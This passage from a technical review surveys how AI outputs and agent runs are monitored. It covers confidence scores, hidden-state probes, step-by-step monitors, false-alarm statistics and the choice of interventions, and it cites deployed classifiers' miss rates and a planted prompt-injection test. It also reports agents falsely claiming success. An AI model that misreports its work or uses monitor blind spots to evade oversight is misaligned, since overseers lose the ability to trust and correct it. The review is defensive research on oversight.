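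Before the models answered, Nguyen also asked them whether they were confident they could answer correctly, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. This takes less than a second but had an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.64 on MMLU-Pro. Giving Qwen-2.5-7B closely related reference material raised its AUROC from 0.562 to 0.599. When the material included weaker matches, the AUROC fell to 0.511.

The average over the whole answer can be computed only after the model finishes writing, which took 1.5 to 4.8 seconds in these tests. In *Invoke Interfaces Only When Needed*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose a score that tracks how errors build up while a small model is still writing, so the system can call a large model partway through. Their method requires no extra training.

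Token probabilities are better for ranking answers than for estimating the chance of error. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) reports this pattern for classification tasks, where ordinary language models matched Jev in accuracy and AUROC but were generally worse calibrated.

### Disagreement between sampled answers

A model that is sure of a fact can still be unsure how to phrase it. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" share one meaning, but the model divides its probability among them, so each phrasing gets a lower probability than the fact itself. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues tested in 2024, removes this effect by sampling several answers to the same question, grouping those with the same meaning, and measuring how widely the answers spread over the groups.

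Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A language model makes this comparison, which is easier than judging whether either answer is true. For groups *C*<sub>1</sub>, *C*<sub>2</sub> and so on, semantic entropy is:

$$SE = -\sum_i P(C_i)\,\ln P(C_i)$$

If token probabilities are available, a group's probability is the sum of its answers' probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities of all groups sum to one. If they aren't, it is the fraction of sampled answers that fall in the group. This second method needs only the text of the answers and worked about as well.

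For example, a model answers the sotorasib question ten times. Six answers name G12C in various wordings, three name G12D and one names a different protein. The group probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

$$SE = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

The result would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differed.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions. With ten samples per question, its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping step and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. Grouping can create false alarms. When a model gave the full launch date of a television service in some samples and only the year in others, the software put them in different groups and flagged the answer, although the samples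 did not contradict each other.

Longer texts require more work because they contain many facts. For biographies written by GPT-4, the software split each text into claims. For each claim, it wrote questions that the claim would answer, then sampled three new answers to every question. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly about them, but the test had only 150 claims. The main obstacle to using the method as a monitor is the extra computation. A small model can group the answers, but the large model has to produce all the extra ones.

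### A small model as a stand-in

In 2023, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 did not expose their token probabilities. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) therefore had Llama 2 70B answer the same question by itself, and used its confidence in its own answer as the confidence score for GPT-4's answer.

On twelve question-answering datasets, replacing GPT-3.5's stated confidence with Llama's score raised the average AUROC from 0.51 to 0.71. For GPT-4, the same change raised it only from about 0.65 to 0.66. Combining the two signals worked better. GPT-4 had stated a confidence of 0.9 on half of all questions, so many of its answers were tied. Adding 0.1% of Llama's score to GPT-4's stated confidence broke these ties and raised the AUROC to 0.69.

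The method depends on the same questions being hard for both models. The correlation between which questions GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B answered correctly was 0.39, compared with 0.19 for GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B. A stand-in is therefore likely to get worse as the gap between the models grows, because more questions, like the one about sotorasib, can be answered only by the large model. The score also doesn't depend on what the large model wrote, so if Llama has high confidence in one answer and GPT-4 gives another, GPT-4's answer still receives a high score. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Llama's confidence had an AUROC of only about 0.54, while GPT-4's stated confidence reached 0.67.

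### Predicting correctness from the question

A developer with labelled answers can train a small model to predict whether the large one will be right. Nguyen trained a simple classifier for each of the three models on 1,000 questions, using a numerical representation of the question's content. On new MMLU-Pro questions, these classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.68, about the same as token probabilities. On TriviaQA they fell to 0.51 to 0.56, barely better than guessing, while token probabilities improved. The classifiers' performance levelled off at 250 to 500 labelled examples.

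Nguyen's explanation is that the classifiers had learned which kinds of MMLU-Pro question were difficult, which did not help with trivia. Farquhar and colleagues saw a similar decline in a classifier trained on hidden states. Nguyen tested simplified versions of an existing router, so a more elaborate classifier might transfer better. But such a predictor, like a router, does not use the answer.

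A predictor of this kind can still help with escalation. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (Warren and Dras, 2025) describes a cascade in which Llama 2 13B answers first and Llama 2 70B takes over difficult questions. Escalation improves the answer only if the small model is wrong and the large one is right. The small model's confidence does not indicate whether the large model will be right, so a question that both models would get wrong looks like a good candidate for escalation.

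Warren and Dras used a third model, with 86 million parameters, to estimate the large model's chance of answering correctly without running it. They first ran Llama 2 70B on the training questions, sorted its answers into ten bins by entropy and measured the accuracy in each bin. They then trained the third model to predict a question's bin accuracy from the question alone. On MMLU, its predictions separated the large model's right and wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.724, but they were poorly calibrated. Another classifier decided whether to escalate, using this prediction and the probabilities that the 13-billion-parameter model gave each option at several internal layers.

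The usual rule escalates whenever the small model's top probability is low. When that rule escalated 20% of questions, the new system matched its accuracy by escalating only 9% to 18%, depending on the dataset. Across all settings, the new system reduced total computation by 5.8% to 42.5%. The largest reduction was on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. That reduction probably came from the internal layers, because the system did slightly better overall on BoolQ without the tiny model. Both main models belong to the same family, and the tests used only questions with fixed options.

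### Checking claims against a source

A source check compares the answer with a document, so it does not depend on how confident any model was when writing the answer. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes how systems such as SAFE and FActScore do this. They extract the claims from a text, search for evidence on each one, and have a language model judge whether the evidence supports it. One sentence can contain tens of claims, and each may need several searches and model calls. If a ten-sentence answer had five claims per sentence and each claim needed two searches, the system would make 100 searches and 50 judgments. That may be acceptable for checking a report before it is published, but it is too slow for checking text as a model writes it.

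Checking claims against a source takes much less compute if the source is already in the request, as when a model summarises a document. A small monitor can then judge each claim in a single pass, but Jev's results on LLM-AggreFact suggest only moderate accuracy. An unsupported claim may also be true but missing from the document.

Classifiers can also find unsupported text using the monitored model's hidden states. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) describes classifiers trained on the hidden states of models that were summarising documents, answering from given knowledge or describing data. In two of these three tasks, the classifiers marked unsupported passages at least as well as an expert human annotator.

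### Probes for invented names, dates and citations

Obeso and colleagues extended this approach to text without a source document by training such classifiers, called probes, to flag invented entities, including people, dates and citations. The basic probe, the simplest kind of hidden-state head, scores each token as the model writes it.

An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because only some of them may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". If the tokens in that phrase score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.85, the phrase scores 0.85. Using their average, 0.30, would probably miss the error. Training first fits the label of every token, then gradually shifts to the highest-scoring token in each entity.

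On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the basic probe had an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. Adding small trainable components to the model's layers raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90. These components can change what the model writes, so Obeso and colleagues added a penalty to limit the change. The probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, although they were trained only on entities.

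Claude Sonnet 4 labeled the entities by searching the web for each one. A human annotator agreed with its labels on 84% of 50 examples. In a test with planted errors, Claude found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The AUROC figures therefore measure agreement with these imperfect labels.

Obeso and colleagues also found that a probe on one model could detect fabrications in text that another model wrote. A developer could therefore monitor a closed model by having a small open-weight model read its output and attaching the probe to the small model.

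### Models rarely notice their own errors while reasoning

Catching the first faulty step in a chain of reasoning would prevent later steps from building on it. The model itself would be the monitor that needs the least extra compute. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) asked four models with 7 to 14.7 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. After every step, the models gave one percentage for their confidence in that step and another for all the work so far. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the reference solution, then located the first error. Of 15,200 attempts, Theron analysed 2,017 faulty ones, all on problems that the model solved in other attempts.

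At the step containing the first error, the models' average confidence in their work so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence dropped by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors, and at no more than 1.6% for any other model. Among steps at the same position in a solution, confidence distinguished faulty work from sound work with an AUROC of only 0.500 to 0.561, with the largest model, Phi-4, at 0.500. A rule that used only the step's number did better, at 0.69 to 0.74, because later steps are more likely to come after a mistake.

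The models did respond to doubt introduced from outside. Theron cut off faulty solutions just after the first error, replaced both percentages with either 10% or 95%, and let the model continue. The models reached the right answer 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often with 10% than with 95%. When the steps were correct, however, using 10% instead of 95% lowered the share of right answers, by as much as 22.8 points when the prompt also told the model to re-examine its work.

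A monitor that inserts doubt must therefore be right often enough to make up for the damage. If doubt gains *g* points on faulty steps and loses *h* points on sound ones, the minimum precision is:

$$\pi^* = \frac{h}{g + h}$$

For Llama without the extra instruction, the gain was 10.2 points and the loss was 13.0 points, so at least 56% of flags must be correct for the gains to offset the losses. This minimum ranged from 20.5% to 81.4% across models and prompts. The lowest value is for Phi-4, which had only 25 suitable problems.

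Theron tested the confidence percentages that models wrote, and the same models' token probabilities might have revealed more. The experiment also never had a model re-read its solution in a separate request. The results are a reason not to rely on the confidence a model states while working, but they do not rule out that a separate monitor of the same size could work. Larger models and models trained to reason at length may behave differently.

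### A separate monitor for each step

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, used a second language model to check a model's reasoning for errors. Their software treats each blank line in the reasoning as the end of a step. After each step, the monitor receives the problem, all earlier steps and the new one, and returns a verdict with an error type, a confidence value, a quotation of the faulty text and an explanation. If the monitor finds an error, the software stops the monitored model.

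The prompt lists nine types of error, including ignored conditions, logical fallacies, calculation errors and loops. It instructs the monitor to judge only the newest step and not to flag tentative remarks such as "Maybe X is true". Otherwise, the monitor could treat normal exploration as a series of mistakes.

The main test measured how often a monitor identified the exact step of the first error in 450 faulty chains:

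| Monitor | With list of error types | Without list |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 87.1% | 63.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 83.6% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.6% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4o | 68.7% | 66.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | – | 68.0% |

The last monitor is a process reward model, trained to score steps in mathematical solutions. It needs no prompt and nearly matched GPT-4o. The list of error types helped most with loops, raising Gemini's accuracy from 2% to 94%. A loop may contain no false statement, so a monitor that checks only for incorrect steps is unlikely to flag it.

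None of the four prompted models found more than 50% of ignored conditions. A step that omits a condition can be valid in itself, so the monitor has to notice what is missing. Gemini found 92% of calculation errors and all of the logical fallacies. Many of the 450 chains came from models that the researchers had manipulated, so the overall accuracy may not apply to ordinary mistakes.

The Gemini monitor raised false alarms on two of 193 correct chains (1.04%), compared with 3.63% for the process reward model. A monitor that checks every step needs a low false alarm rate because the risk accumulates. Theron calculates that at a 5% false alarm rate per step, a solution has only a 77% chance of getting through five correct steps without interruption.

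Splitting the text into steps at blank lines caused a different failure. One model got stuck in a loop that contained no blank lines, so the monitor received the entire loop as a single step. The monitor detected the problem but reached its own output limit while quoting the faulty text, and the total time rose from 42 to 50 seconds. Limiting the length of each step would avoid this. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that calling a large monitor at every step uses considerable computing power, and they suggest training a smaller one for the task.

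### Confident, consistent errors

A model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer and repeat it every time it is asked. If all ten answers to the sotorasib question named G12D, the semantic entropy would be 0, the same as if all ten were correct. In a University of Oxford (2024) announcement of the method, Farquhar said that it would not catch consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures occur when a system is confident and systematic.

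*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the original wrong answer. On science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of mistakes as models get larger.

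Tan and colleagues then tested four signals on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using science and trivia questions. The ranges below cover four models and both sets of questions.

| Signal | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
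| Hidden-state probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy had to fail on the self-consistent errors, because it measures disagreement among sampled answers and the researchers had selected these errors for their lack of it. It is more informative that the other signals also became less accurate, even the probes, which were trained on labelled examples of such errors from the same set of questions.

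A second model can help detect wrong answers because different models often make different confident errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's confident errors. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the answer and trained a probe on that model's hidden states. For science answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on Qwen's own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825, and one on Llama 3.2 3B, which has less than half as many parameters, had 0.813. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.845, and combining Qwen's probe with one on Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879.

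## How accurate the signal must be

Tan and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.88 by combining two probes. Whether that is accurate enough for a given use depends on how rare the problem is, how many times the monitor checks each run, and what the system does when the monitor flags something.

### Precision and the base rate

Take a monitor with detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*, and a problem with base rate *b*. Correct flags make up a share *d* × *b* of all outputs, and false flags a share *f* × (1 − *b*). Precision is therefore:

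$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

The table applies this to a monitor that catches 80% of problems and flags 10% of sound outputs. The last two columns give the false alarm rate the monitor would need to reach a given precision while still catching 80% of problems.

| Base rate | Correct flags per 1,000 outputs | False flags per 1,000 | Precision | Needed for 50% precision | Needed for 90% precision |
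|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 6.2% | 50 | 94 | 35% | 5.3% | 0.59% |
| 0.5% | 4 | 100 | 4% | 0.40% | 0.045% |

The middle row uses the rate of false success in Advani's customer-service runs. When problems are rare, false alarms lower precision far more than misses do. At a base rate of 0.5%, catching every problem instead of 80% would raise precision only from 3.9% to 4.8%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 29%. The same monitor's flags therefore become less reliable as the monitored model improves, because problems become rarer.

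### Why AUROC does not settle the matter

Two monitors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of bad outputs at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose monitor A ranks every bad output above 90% of the sound ones but below the other 10%. Monitor B ranks 80% of the bad outputs above all the sound ones and ranks the rest at random. Both have an AUROC of 0.9. At a threshold that flags 5% of sound outputs, monitor A catches none of the bad outputs and monitor B catches 81%.

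*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a real monitor that behaved much like monitor A. An agent running on Qwen2.5-7B received a tool result containing a planted malicious instruction, and a classifier on the agent's hidden states predicted whether the agent would carry it out. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts. But at a threshold fixed in advance to keep false alarms at 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once in ten attempts.

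This gap is partly because the AUROC measures single attempts, while the alarm figures measure whole cases. The gap was smaller in two other tests that used the same unit for both. In those tests, monitors with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 detected 64% and 72% of their targets, respectively, at the 5% setting. In an exploratory variation, Gao trained a monitor specifically for low false alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its detection rate rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. The approach failed at the 5% setting.

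An operator usually knows how many flags the system or its reviewers can handle. The useful figure is then the detection rate at that number of flags. If the monitor flags a share *q* of all outputs, precision is *d* × *b* / *q*. Advani reports these figures for the decision-tree detector of false success. Per 1,000 runs, of which about 70 are false successes, they come to:

| Runs flagged | False successes found | Detection rate | Precision |
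|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 36 | 51% | 72% |
| 100 | 50 | 72% | 50% |
| 200 | 62 | 89% | 31% |

Doubling the number of reviews from 100 to 200 would find 12 more false successes, and a team can decide whether those are worth the extra work. It could not make that decision from an AUROC. These figures depend on the base rate, however. If only 0.5% of runs were false successes, a monitor that flagged 5% of all runs could not exceed 10% precision, even with perfect ranking.

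### Repeated checks

The precision figures above assume one check per output. If a monitor checks a sound run *n* times, with an independent false alarm probability *p* at each check, the probability of at least one false alarm is:

$$P(\text{any false alarm}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each check has a 1% false-alarm rate and errors are independent, a system that ends the run at the first alarm would stop 39.5% of sound runs over 50 checks. Holding the total to 5% requires a rate of about 0.1% per check. Fifty checks is not extreme, since SOMA checks about every 256 tokens, which would mean about 65 checks in an average AIME solution by Qwen3-8B.

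Real checks are rarely independent, since consecutive ones often read much of the same text, as in SOMA. Gao shows that the total is at least *p* and at most *n* × *p*, whatever the correlation. For a 1% rate and 50 checks, the total would be 1% if the same few runs set off every check, and 50% if no run had more than one false alarm. Because of the upper limit, a rate of 0.1% per check keeps the total over 50 checks at or below 5% even in the worst case. Correlation also limits detection, because 50 similar checks of a bad run give fewer than 50 separate chances to catch the problem.

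A developer can also measure the total false alarm rate over a run directly, by recording the most suspicious score at any check in each sound run and counting how many of these scores exceed the threshold. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) and *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) both define the false alarm rate over the whole run in this way.

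### Accumulating evidence

One remedy is to require more than a single high score. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a classifier at Anthropic that scores every token for harmful content. They average its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one spike cannot block a whole response.

Sadhuka and colleagues' method, e-valuator, weighs the entire sequence of scores. After each step *t* it computes how much more probable the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one:

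$$M_t = \frac{P(\text{scores up to } t \mid \text{the run fails})}{P(\text{scores up to } t \mid \text{the run succeeds})}$$

If these probabilities are exact, the chance that *M* ever reaches 1/α in a successful run is at most α, however long the run. A threshold of 20 therefore limits false alarms to 5% of successful runs. If each new score is twice as probable in a failing run as in a successful one, given the scores before it, the ratio goes from 2 to 4, 8, 16 and 32, and passes the threshold at the fifth check. A score that repeats the previous one changes the ratio little, because the ratio adjusts for earlier scores. SOMA's running total does not make this adjustment.

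Developers estimate the probabilities from past runs, and the estimates can be wrong. A version that relied on the mathematical guarantee exceeded its permitted false alarm rate on two of three datasets. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the threshold on a separate set of successful runs. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with a permitted false alarm rate of 40%, e-valuator caught 78% of failing runs and flagged 31% of successful ones. A threshold on single scores, set the same way, caught 36% and flagged 12%. Accumulating scores improved detection, but both false alarm rates are probably too high for a system that stops runs automatically.

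Even with calibrated scores, many successful runs can receive a low score at some point, because calibration only determines what fraction of low-scoring runs succeed.

Ordinary statistical tests also raise too many false alarms when applied repeatedly to incoming data. *Who Drifted* (2026) compares methods for detecting when a language model judge's standards have changed. A common test raised a false alarm in 75% of unchanged data streams on one dataset and 67% on another, while a test designed for continuous use did so in about 3%.

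### Alarms that come too late

A monitor that waits for more evidence can raise a correct alarm too late, for example at the fifth check when the agent deleted a database at the second. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as a long-established statistical problem, in which a detector has to limit false alarms while keeping the delay short.

An alarm raised after the damage is done should count as a miss. Suppose the monitor with 80% detection and a 10% false alarm rate raises half of its correct alarms too late. Its useful detection rate is then 40%, and at a base rate of 6.2%, only about 17% of its flags are both correct and in time.

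In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how early different detectors warn that an agent's run will fail. On three of four benchmarks, two older detectors flagged 81% to 100% of failed runs, but only when little of the run was left. Averaged over settings, the older detectors gave warnings with 3% to 12% of the run left, compared with 15% to 39% for PrefixGuard, a small network trained on records of each step. PrefixGuard flagged 56% to 93% of failed runs with a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms. In one example, it raised the alarm at step 13 of a run that failed at step 20.

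Studies disagree on whether accumulating evidence delays alarms. Schirmer and colleagues found that a single threshold flagged wrong mathematical solutions about halfway through, while e-valuator, which accumulates evidence, caught more of them but much later. When Sadhuka and colleagues, who developed e-valuator, tested it on problems from the same collection, it raised alarms sooner than the alternatives, after 5.5 steps on average compared with at least 6.8. The two groups used different models, and Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over solutions that a monitor caught. Catching additional difficult cases near the end therefore increases a monitor's average delay.

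How much a delay matters depends on the harm the monitor is meant to prevent. If a monitor is late to stop unnecessary reasoning, it still saves the tokens the model would have gone on to generate. But an irreversible action has to be checked beforehand, and the agent has to wait for the result.

### How much test data a claim needs

Suppose that a monitor raises no false alarms on *n* sound cases. If its true false alarm rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

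$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A monitor that raises no false alarms on 100 sound cases could therefore still have a false alarm rate of 3%. Showing that the rate is below 5% requires 59 sound cases without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 0.1% requires 2,995. If there is one false alarm, showing that the rate is below 0.1% requires about 4,700 cases.

The cases also have to be independent. One of Gao's tests followed a web agent through 173 runs and produced 2,237 checks, but the sound runs came from only 28 task templates. Gao had only 23 sound templates for setting the threshold. Even a 10% limit needs 29, so Gao set no threshold.

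A large test set does not help if its cases differ from those in deployment. In the experiment with planted instructions, thresholds that should have kept the false alarm rate to 10% produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new tasks. For the 18.7% result, Gao calculates that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large less than 0.2% of the time.

Detection rates are harder to measure because doing so requires examples of real problems. At a base rate of 0.5%, someone would have to label about 20,000 outputs to find 100 bad ones. Developers often use planted or synthetic problems instead, which may be easier or harder to detect than real ones.

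### Published error rates

Few operators publish error rates from real traffic. The closest available figures come from three deployed or nearly deployed monitors from 2025 and 2026, all of which look for dangerous actions or harmful content and don't assess whether work is finished or correct.

Claude Code's auto mode uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check an agent's riskier tool calls before they run, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the error rates. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's Auto-review, which similarly checks actions that Codex proposes to take outside its sandbox, a restricted environment. Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers screen conversations with Claude for help with weapons of mass destruction, and the team ran the newest version on real traffic in December 2025.

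| Monitor | Flags on real traffic | Missed problems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls, counted as false alarms | 17% of 52 real cases; 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic ones |
| Codex Auto-review | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox | 9.7% of synthetic cases of agents exceeding their instructions |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 0.05% of queries | No rate; one serious breach in about 198,000 attempts by testers |

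Only the auto mode figure is a measured false alarm rate. The other two include correct flags, so they are better read as rough upper limits. The auto mode rate of 0.4% is also fairly precise, because it reflects 40 false alarms in 10,000 calls, which puts the true rate between about 0.3% and 0.5%. The 17% miss rate is much less certain, because it is based on 52 cases and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

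Anthropic does not report how common dangerous calls are, so auto mode's precision is unknown. If one checked call in 1,000 were dangerous, about 17% of blocks would be correct. Over 50 independent checks, a session with no dangerous calls would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. Auto mode is usable at this rate because a block does not end the session. The agent receives the reason and tries something else, and Claude Code turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, contained a block, but not how many of those blocks were mistaken.

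The same announcement reports that auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands planted in a study with 1,053 paid testers, who caught only 13.6% themselves. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, on besthub.dev, summarises a stress test with much worse results. In that test, 81% of dangerous actions went through and auto mode blocked 19.8% of safe ones. The test used 128 scenarios that varied in how specific and risky the request was, and 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier. It does not represent ordinary use, and the article is a second-hand account, but the difference between the two results is a reason not to apply a published error rate to a different mix of cases.

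### Which uses tolerate a poor signal

Sampling outputs for human review requires the least accurate signal. If 0.5% of outputs have problems, a reviewer who reads 100 random outputs has about a 39% chance of finding at least one. A reviewer who reads 100 outputs flagged by a monitor with 4% precision will find about four. This is a large improvement, even though about 96 of the flags are false.

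Many false alarms are also acceptable in a fast first check if a better check follows. Auto mode's first stage flags 8.5% of safe calls. A second stage, in which the model reasons before it decides, removes about 95% of those false alarms, though the miss rate on real cases rises from 6.6% to 17%. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, the first stage sends 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, and the full system flags less than 1% of those queries.

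Reminders can work with a fairly poor signal, but they can also do harm. In Theron's test without the extra instruction to re-examine the work, the loss from inserting doubt into correct solutions ranged from 3.5 percentage points for the Qwen model to 18.1 for Phi-4. The acceptable number of mistaken reminders therefore depends on how easily the monitored model abandons correct work.

An automatic stop needs a much more accurate signal, because a false alarm destroys good work and the model cannot ignore it. At its strictest published setting, Advani's detector would stop 14 of 930 successful runs to catch 36 of 70 false successes. If a monitor checks 50 times per run, its false-alarm rate must be no higher than about 0.1% per check to keep mistaken stops to 5% of sound runs. Even auto mode's rate, 0.4%, is about four times that. Of the three deployed systems, only Constitutional Classifiers++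 has a flag rate below 0.1% per check, and it is also the only one designed to block a response outright.

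## Setting the threshold and choosing the intervention

An operator has to choose the intervention and the threshold together. SOMA, for example, requires less evidence for a reminder than for a takeover.

### From logging to handing over

The table lists six interventions, roughly from mildest to strongest.

| Intervention | Cost | What it can repair | Damage after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
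| Log the alarm and continue | Almost none | Nothing in this run, but the record helps to set thresholds later | None to the output |
| Remind the model | A few dozen tokens | Lapses the model can correct itself, such as a skipped test | The model may abandon correct work |
| Retry | Another attempt at the step or task | Errors that do not recur on a second attempt | A worse attempt may replace a good one |
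| Stop | Almost none | Nothing already wrong, but it prevents further spending and harm | Loss of the unfinished work |
| Switch to a stronger model | The stronger model's price, including reading the task again | Errors the stronger model does not share | Extra spending, and sometimes a worse answer |
| Hand over to a person | The person's time, and a delay | Errors that need outside knowledge or permission | Wasted time, and less attention for later cases |

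A stronger intervention doesn't always use more resources or do more harm when triggered by mistake. Stopping uses almost no resources, but a mistaken stop can waste an hour of work. If the monitor sends a sound output to a person by mistake, the person will usually just approve it. A retry does little against the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied, because the model tends to give the same wrong answer again. With agents, a retry may also require undoing earlier actions, which software can do for a changed file but not for a sent email.

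Logging an alarm and waiting can be the best choice, because agents often correct their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in recordings of agents that operated websites and desktop programs. The agents resolved 725 of the errors (52%) without help, typically within two or three steps. In one run, the agent typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar instead of the airline's search form, noticed the mistake one step later, and reopened the airline's site three steps after that. On the desktop and browser tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 45.6% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 65.9%, so an operator may need to intervene less often after upgrading the agent.

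Some recoveries took much longer, up to 78 steps. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they resolved all their errors, but they did no better when they resolved some (18.0%) than when they resolved none (20.6%). Duan and colleagues also trained a model to predict, from the last few steps, whether an agent would resolve an error. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model identified 64% of the errors that remained unresolved, and 72% of its warnings were correct. The researchers did not intervene, so it is unknown whether acting on these predictions would improve results. Waiting for an agent to recover is also unsuitable when its next action is irreversible.

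### Calculating the threshold from costs

Let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong and *L* the loss from an error that nobody corrects. The intervention costs *c*, repairs a share *r* of errors, and does average damage *d* to a sound output. Without the intervention, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the expected loss is *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*d*. The second is lower when:

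$$p > \frac{c + d}{rL + d}$$

Suppose an uncorrected error costs $50. A human check costs $2 per output, corrects 90% of errors, and does not damage sound outputs. The threshold is 2 / (0.9 × 50), or about 4.4%. The table compares this check with two other interventions, using invented figures.

| Intervention | Cost *c* | Share repaired *r* | Damage *d* | Threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reminder | $0.01 | 10% | $0.10 | 2.2% |
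| Human check | $2.00 | 90% | $0 | 4.4% |
| Automatic takeover by a stronger model | $0.50 | 50% | $20.00 | 45.6% |

The takeover costs a quarter as much as the human check, but its threshold is ten times as high because it often ruins sound work.

Each threshold compares one intervention with doing nothing. An operator with several options should choose the one with the largest net benefit, *prL* − *c* − (1 − *p*)*d*. With these figures, the reminder is best when *p* is between 2.2% and 4.7%, and the human check is best above 4.7%. The takeover's net benefit is $18.50 lower than the human check's at every probability, so a takeover makes sense only when nobody can check the output in time.

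Self-correction raises the threshold. If the agent would repair half of its errors without the check, the expected loss from an error falls to $25, and the threshold for the human check doubles to 8.9%.

The formula requires accurate probabilities, particularly near the threshold. Jev's under-confidence made a similar rule useless in the phishing test by Sharma and colleagues. An operator can correct for this by replacing each score with the error rate among past outputs with similar scores.

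Doctors face the same decision when they choose whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* discusses Pauker and Kassirer's classic rule of treating a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. The formula for monitors reduces to this rule, with *B* = *rL* and *H* = *d*, if the intervention itself costs nothing.

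### When an accurate monitor makes results worse

Few developers know how much damage their interventions do. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured it by running agents on the same tasks with and without a monitor. They counted a run that the intervention spoiled as being as bad as any other failure, and they ignored the cost of intervening. If the intervention spoils a share *δ* of the runs that would have succeeded, the damage *d* is *δL*, and the threshold becomes:

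$$p > \frac{\delta}{r + \delta}$$

Here *p* is the agent's failure rate without the monitor, and *r* and *δ* are measured over all runs, including those without an alarm. The formula therefore tests whether the whole system is worth using, not whether to act on a particular alarm.

The monitor, which had 0.6 billion parameters, predicted run failures with an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. On HotPotQA questions, MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded in 64.0% of runs without the monitor and in 35% to 39% with it. Qwen-3-8B's success rate fell by 2 to 7 percentage points, and GLM-4.7's fell by up to 4.

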